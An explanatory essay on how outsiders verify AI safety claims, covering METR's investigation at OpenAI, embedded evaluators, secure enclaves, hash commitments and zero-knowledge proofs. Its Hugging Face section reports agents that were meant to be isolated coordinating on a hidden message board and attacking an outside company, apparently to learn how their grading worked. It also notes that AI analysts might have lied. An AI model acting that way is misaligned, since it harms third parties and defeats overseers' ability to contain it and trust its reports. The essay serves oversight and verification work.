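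The terms are sometimes less favourable. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers cannot tell whether the approval process changed the text.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, found in six days at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the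 attack. They seemed to be trying to learn how the test's automatic grading worked.

OpenAI at first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted in a draft that transcripts were missing, OpenAI invited it back and supplied many more, for a total of about 1,300. METR then took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's activity. Sampling messages this way is a good check for omissions by a developer, though here OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the copy of the board.

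METR spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and found the company forthcoming, but it listed several limits:

- **Scope.** The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. They excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended and how the behaviour arose in training.
- **The model.** METR could not run the main model involved. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.
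- **Publication.** METR could describe the general terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had more than a hundred.
- **Analysis.** The transcripts were too long to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Other copies of that model had used the message board, and METR could not rule out that its AI analysts had lied.

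METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. It also admitted that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stood by their main findings. The admission is to METR's credit, but a reviewer that depends on invitations is in a weaker position than an accident investigator with legal powers.

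Shortly before the investigation, METR had said that investigators would need to be able to run every model involved and search the training data for similar incidents to do a thorough job, according to The Decoder. METR could not do either at OpenAI.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised the same, with "employee-like access". An evaluator present during a model's training can notice problems that nobody thought to report.

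Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. That seems right, since Accenture could lose far more than an evaluation contract if it displeased Anthropic. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

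Early in OpenAI's programme, the company fired three safety employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms they announced:

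| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; restrictions on publishing what employees say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
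| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms are better than those METR had in June. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a cut weakens its conclusions. It can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

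The assessors still have far less access than an employee. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That will deter the people with the most to tell, particularly after the firings. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. None of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which thezvi considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

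Export law may complicate such arrangements too, because showing a British evaluator controlled technical information at OpenAI's offices can be a deemed export.

### Running the test inside protected hardware

An evaluator who tests a company's model over the internet normally has to send the company the test questions. Even if the company promises not to keep them, they could end up in training data by accident. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on the evaluator's own computers, but companies rarely share the weights of their best models.

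A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer, can solve this problem. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so even the machine's owner cannot read it. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, with UK AISI and Anthropic. Neither partner risked any secrets, because the trial used public substitutes. It used GPT-2, a 2019 model whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of UK AISI's test.

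The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The trial showed that two organisations could approve and carry out a joint test this way, but five rows are too few to learn anything useful about a model.

The only public dollar figure is for development. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* records that Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $10,943,400 over two years. NVIDIA, which makes the chips, says the protection slows the computation by less than 5 percent.

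Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced a trial with real secrets on both sides. It used Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose size Google has not disclosed. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks, with questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test on harmful content in a Singaporean context. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the method:

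1. One party starts an enclave in a data centre. It can switch the enclave off but cannot see inside.
2. The chip calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the software running in the enclave, and signs it with a secret key from the factory. Each party checks the fingerprint against the software it agreed to.
3. The parties review each other's code. If one hides a trade secret, a program checks that the hidden part uses only approved functions that cannot send data out.
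4. The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted.
5. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test, releases the result to whoever they agreed should receive it, and shuts down.

In the trial, Google did not see the questions or the answers, and the evaluators did not see Gemini's weights. The trial showed that the method works with a commercial model, but the partners published no scores, so nobody else learned how safe Gemini is.

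This method is secure only if the cloud company and the chipmaker don't conspire against the user. The cloud company in the 2024 trial was Microsoft, which had no model in the test, but in 2026 it was Google, whose own model was being tested. Google's services also signed and verified the report of what software was running. Some of Gemini's code was proprietary, and rewriting it for inspection would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted that it could not check everything. The evaluators therefore had to trust Google more than the term "double-blind" implies, though none of this suggests that Google cheated. Using another company's data centre would be a clear improvement.

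Attackers have broken into earlier enclaves by measuring side effects such as timing, and a large model spread over many chips gives them more to measure. Secrecy also prevents the developer from seeing which questions its model failed, so the developer cannot fix the fault or dispute the marking unless the evaluator agrees to discuss the answers.

American and Chinese institutes would have further problems. A Chinese tester would have to trust American chips, and the NVIDIA H100 used in both trials needs a US licence for export to China. Running a model in an enclave also does not exempt its answers from export law.

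### Fixing a test set with a hash

An evaluator can use the same kind of fingerprint that identifies an enclave's software to prove that they did not change a test after seeing the results. SHA-256, a standard method, turns any file into a string of 64 characters. The string for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the string for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same string, or to recover an unknown file from its string.

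Suppose an institute in London writes 200 secret questions. On 1 March it publishes their hash, and in June it reports that a model answered 160 correctly. It then shows the questions in confidence to a specialist in São Paulo, who calculates the hash herself. If her hash matches the published one, the institute had written the questions by 1 March and has not changed them since. The institute should add a long random number to the file before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess the contents of a short file and check the guess against the hash.

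The institute can also hash each question separately and later reveal only some of them. If 20 of the 200 are badly flawed, a specialist who picks ten at random has about a two in three chance of seeing at least one bad one. The specialist has to choose the questions because the institute could otherwise show her its ten best.

A hash doesn't prove that the institute marked the answers correctly, or even ran the test. The institute could also publish hashes of ten different test sets and reveal only the one that gave a convenient result. Readers should expect the institute to account for every hash it has published.

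### Proving an answer without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that a red ball and a green ball differ in colour, without telling him which is which. Ben puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and asks Ana whether he did. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, Ben is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

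With an AI model, the developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works much like a hash. It then produces a proof that those weights give a particular answer to a particular question. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. By combining such proofs, the developer could show that the model scored 160 out of 200 under an agreed marking rule, and could also hide the questions from the public. Unlike an enclave, this method cannot keep the test secret from the developer, who needs the questions to make the proof. The evaluator can at least publish a hash of the questions first and hand them over only after the developer has committed to the weights.

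The proof covers only the model with those weights. It does not show that customers get the same model unless the developer also proves that the answers customers receive come from it. Most systems convert the model's numbers into whole numbers to make the mathematics manageable, so they prove what a close approximation of the model would output.

The main obstacle is computing time. In 2024 researchers at the University of Waterloo reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes on a graphics processor that would normally complete the pass in seconds. Checking the proof also took only seconds. At that rate, proving 1,000 short answers would take the processor about ten days. zkGPT, a system published in 2025, needed less than 25 seconds for a version of GPT-2, but that model is about a hundred times smaller. Proofs are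 getting faster, and a developer might already be able to produce one for a few important answers. The transcripts in the Hugging Face case were often millions of words or word fragments long, and proving even one of those would be infeasible at present speeds.

### The warhead proposal of 2014

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. A country that promises to dismantle warheads must convince an inspector that the objects it destroys are real warheads, but it will not let the inspector see their design. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical zero-knowledge test for this problem in *Nature*.

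The host places two objects behind screens, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine and the one it plans to dismantle, and fires neutrons through each. Detectors on the far side count the neutrons that get through. These counts would reveal the design, so the host secretly preloads each detector with a count. If a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons reach one detector and 450 reach another, the host starts them at 700 and 550, so that every detector finishes at 1,000. A fake that let 500 neutrons reach the first detector would bring it to 1,200.

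The host might try to cheat by preparing one set of detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspector chooses at random which set goes behind which object. If the set prepared for the fake goes behind the genuine warhead, the totals are uneven, so a cheating host has a one in two chance of being caught each time. After ten rounds, the chance of escaping is one in 1,024. In 2016 a team that included Glaser and Goldston tested the idea on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes.

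The proposal has one advantage over an enclave for countries that distrust each other, which is that its detectors have no electronics, so neither side has to trust the other's chips. But the inspector learns only that two objects match, which is easier to establish than what most AI tests try to measure. Someone inspecting AI models could similarly use a hash to check that the model in a data centre is the one an institute tested earlier. Testing whether a new model is safe can't work this way, because there is no accepted example of a safe model to compare it with. Somebody has to decide what a safe model would do and write a test for it.

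### Whether it was the right test

A developer might prove that its model refused 198 of 200 requests for help with a weapon, and that nobody changed the questions. If every question was a single blunt request in English, the result is little evidence of how the model would respond to an attacker who spreads the request over twenty messages in another language. METR's reviewers can raise this objection if the agreed scope allows it, but an enclave or a mathematical proof establishes only that a computer did what the parties told it to do.

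Checking a result is hard even for evaluators who can see all the material behind it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the test setting. Anka Reuel of Stanford University added that results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents working together.

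More people should therefore examine the test, even if few can see all of it. An institute could publish how it chose the subjects, who marked the answers and what kinds of attack it left out. Several institutes could also test the same model with separately written secret questions, as AVERI and Singapore's institute did with Gemini. A team in California might not think of the harmful content that worries Singapore, and one institute's mistake would matter less if the others had not copied it. Once an institute has replaced its questions, it can publish the old ones for experts in any country to criticise, except for detailed questions about weapons, which would still be dangerous.
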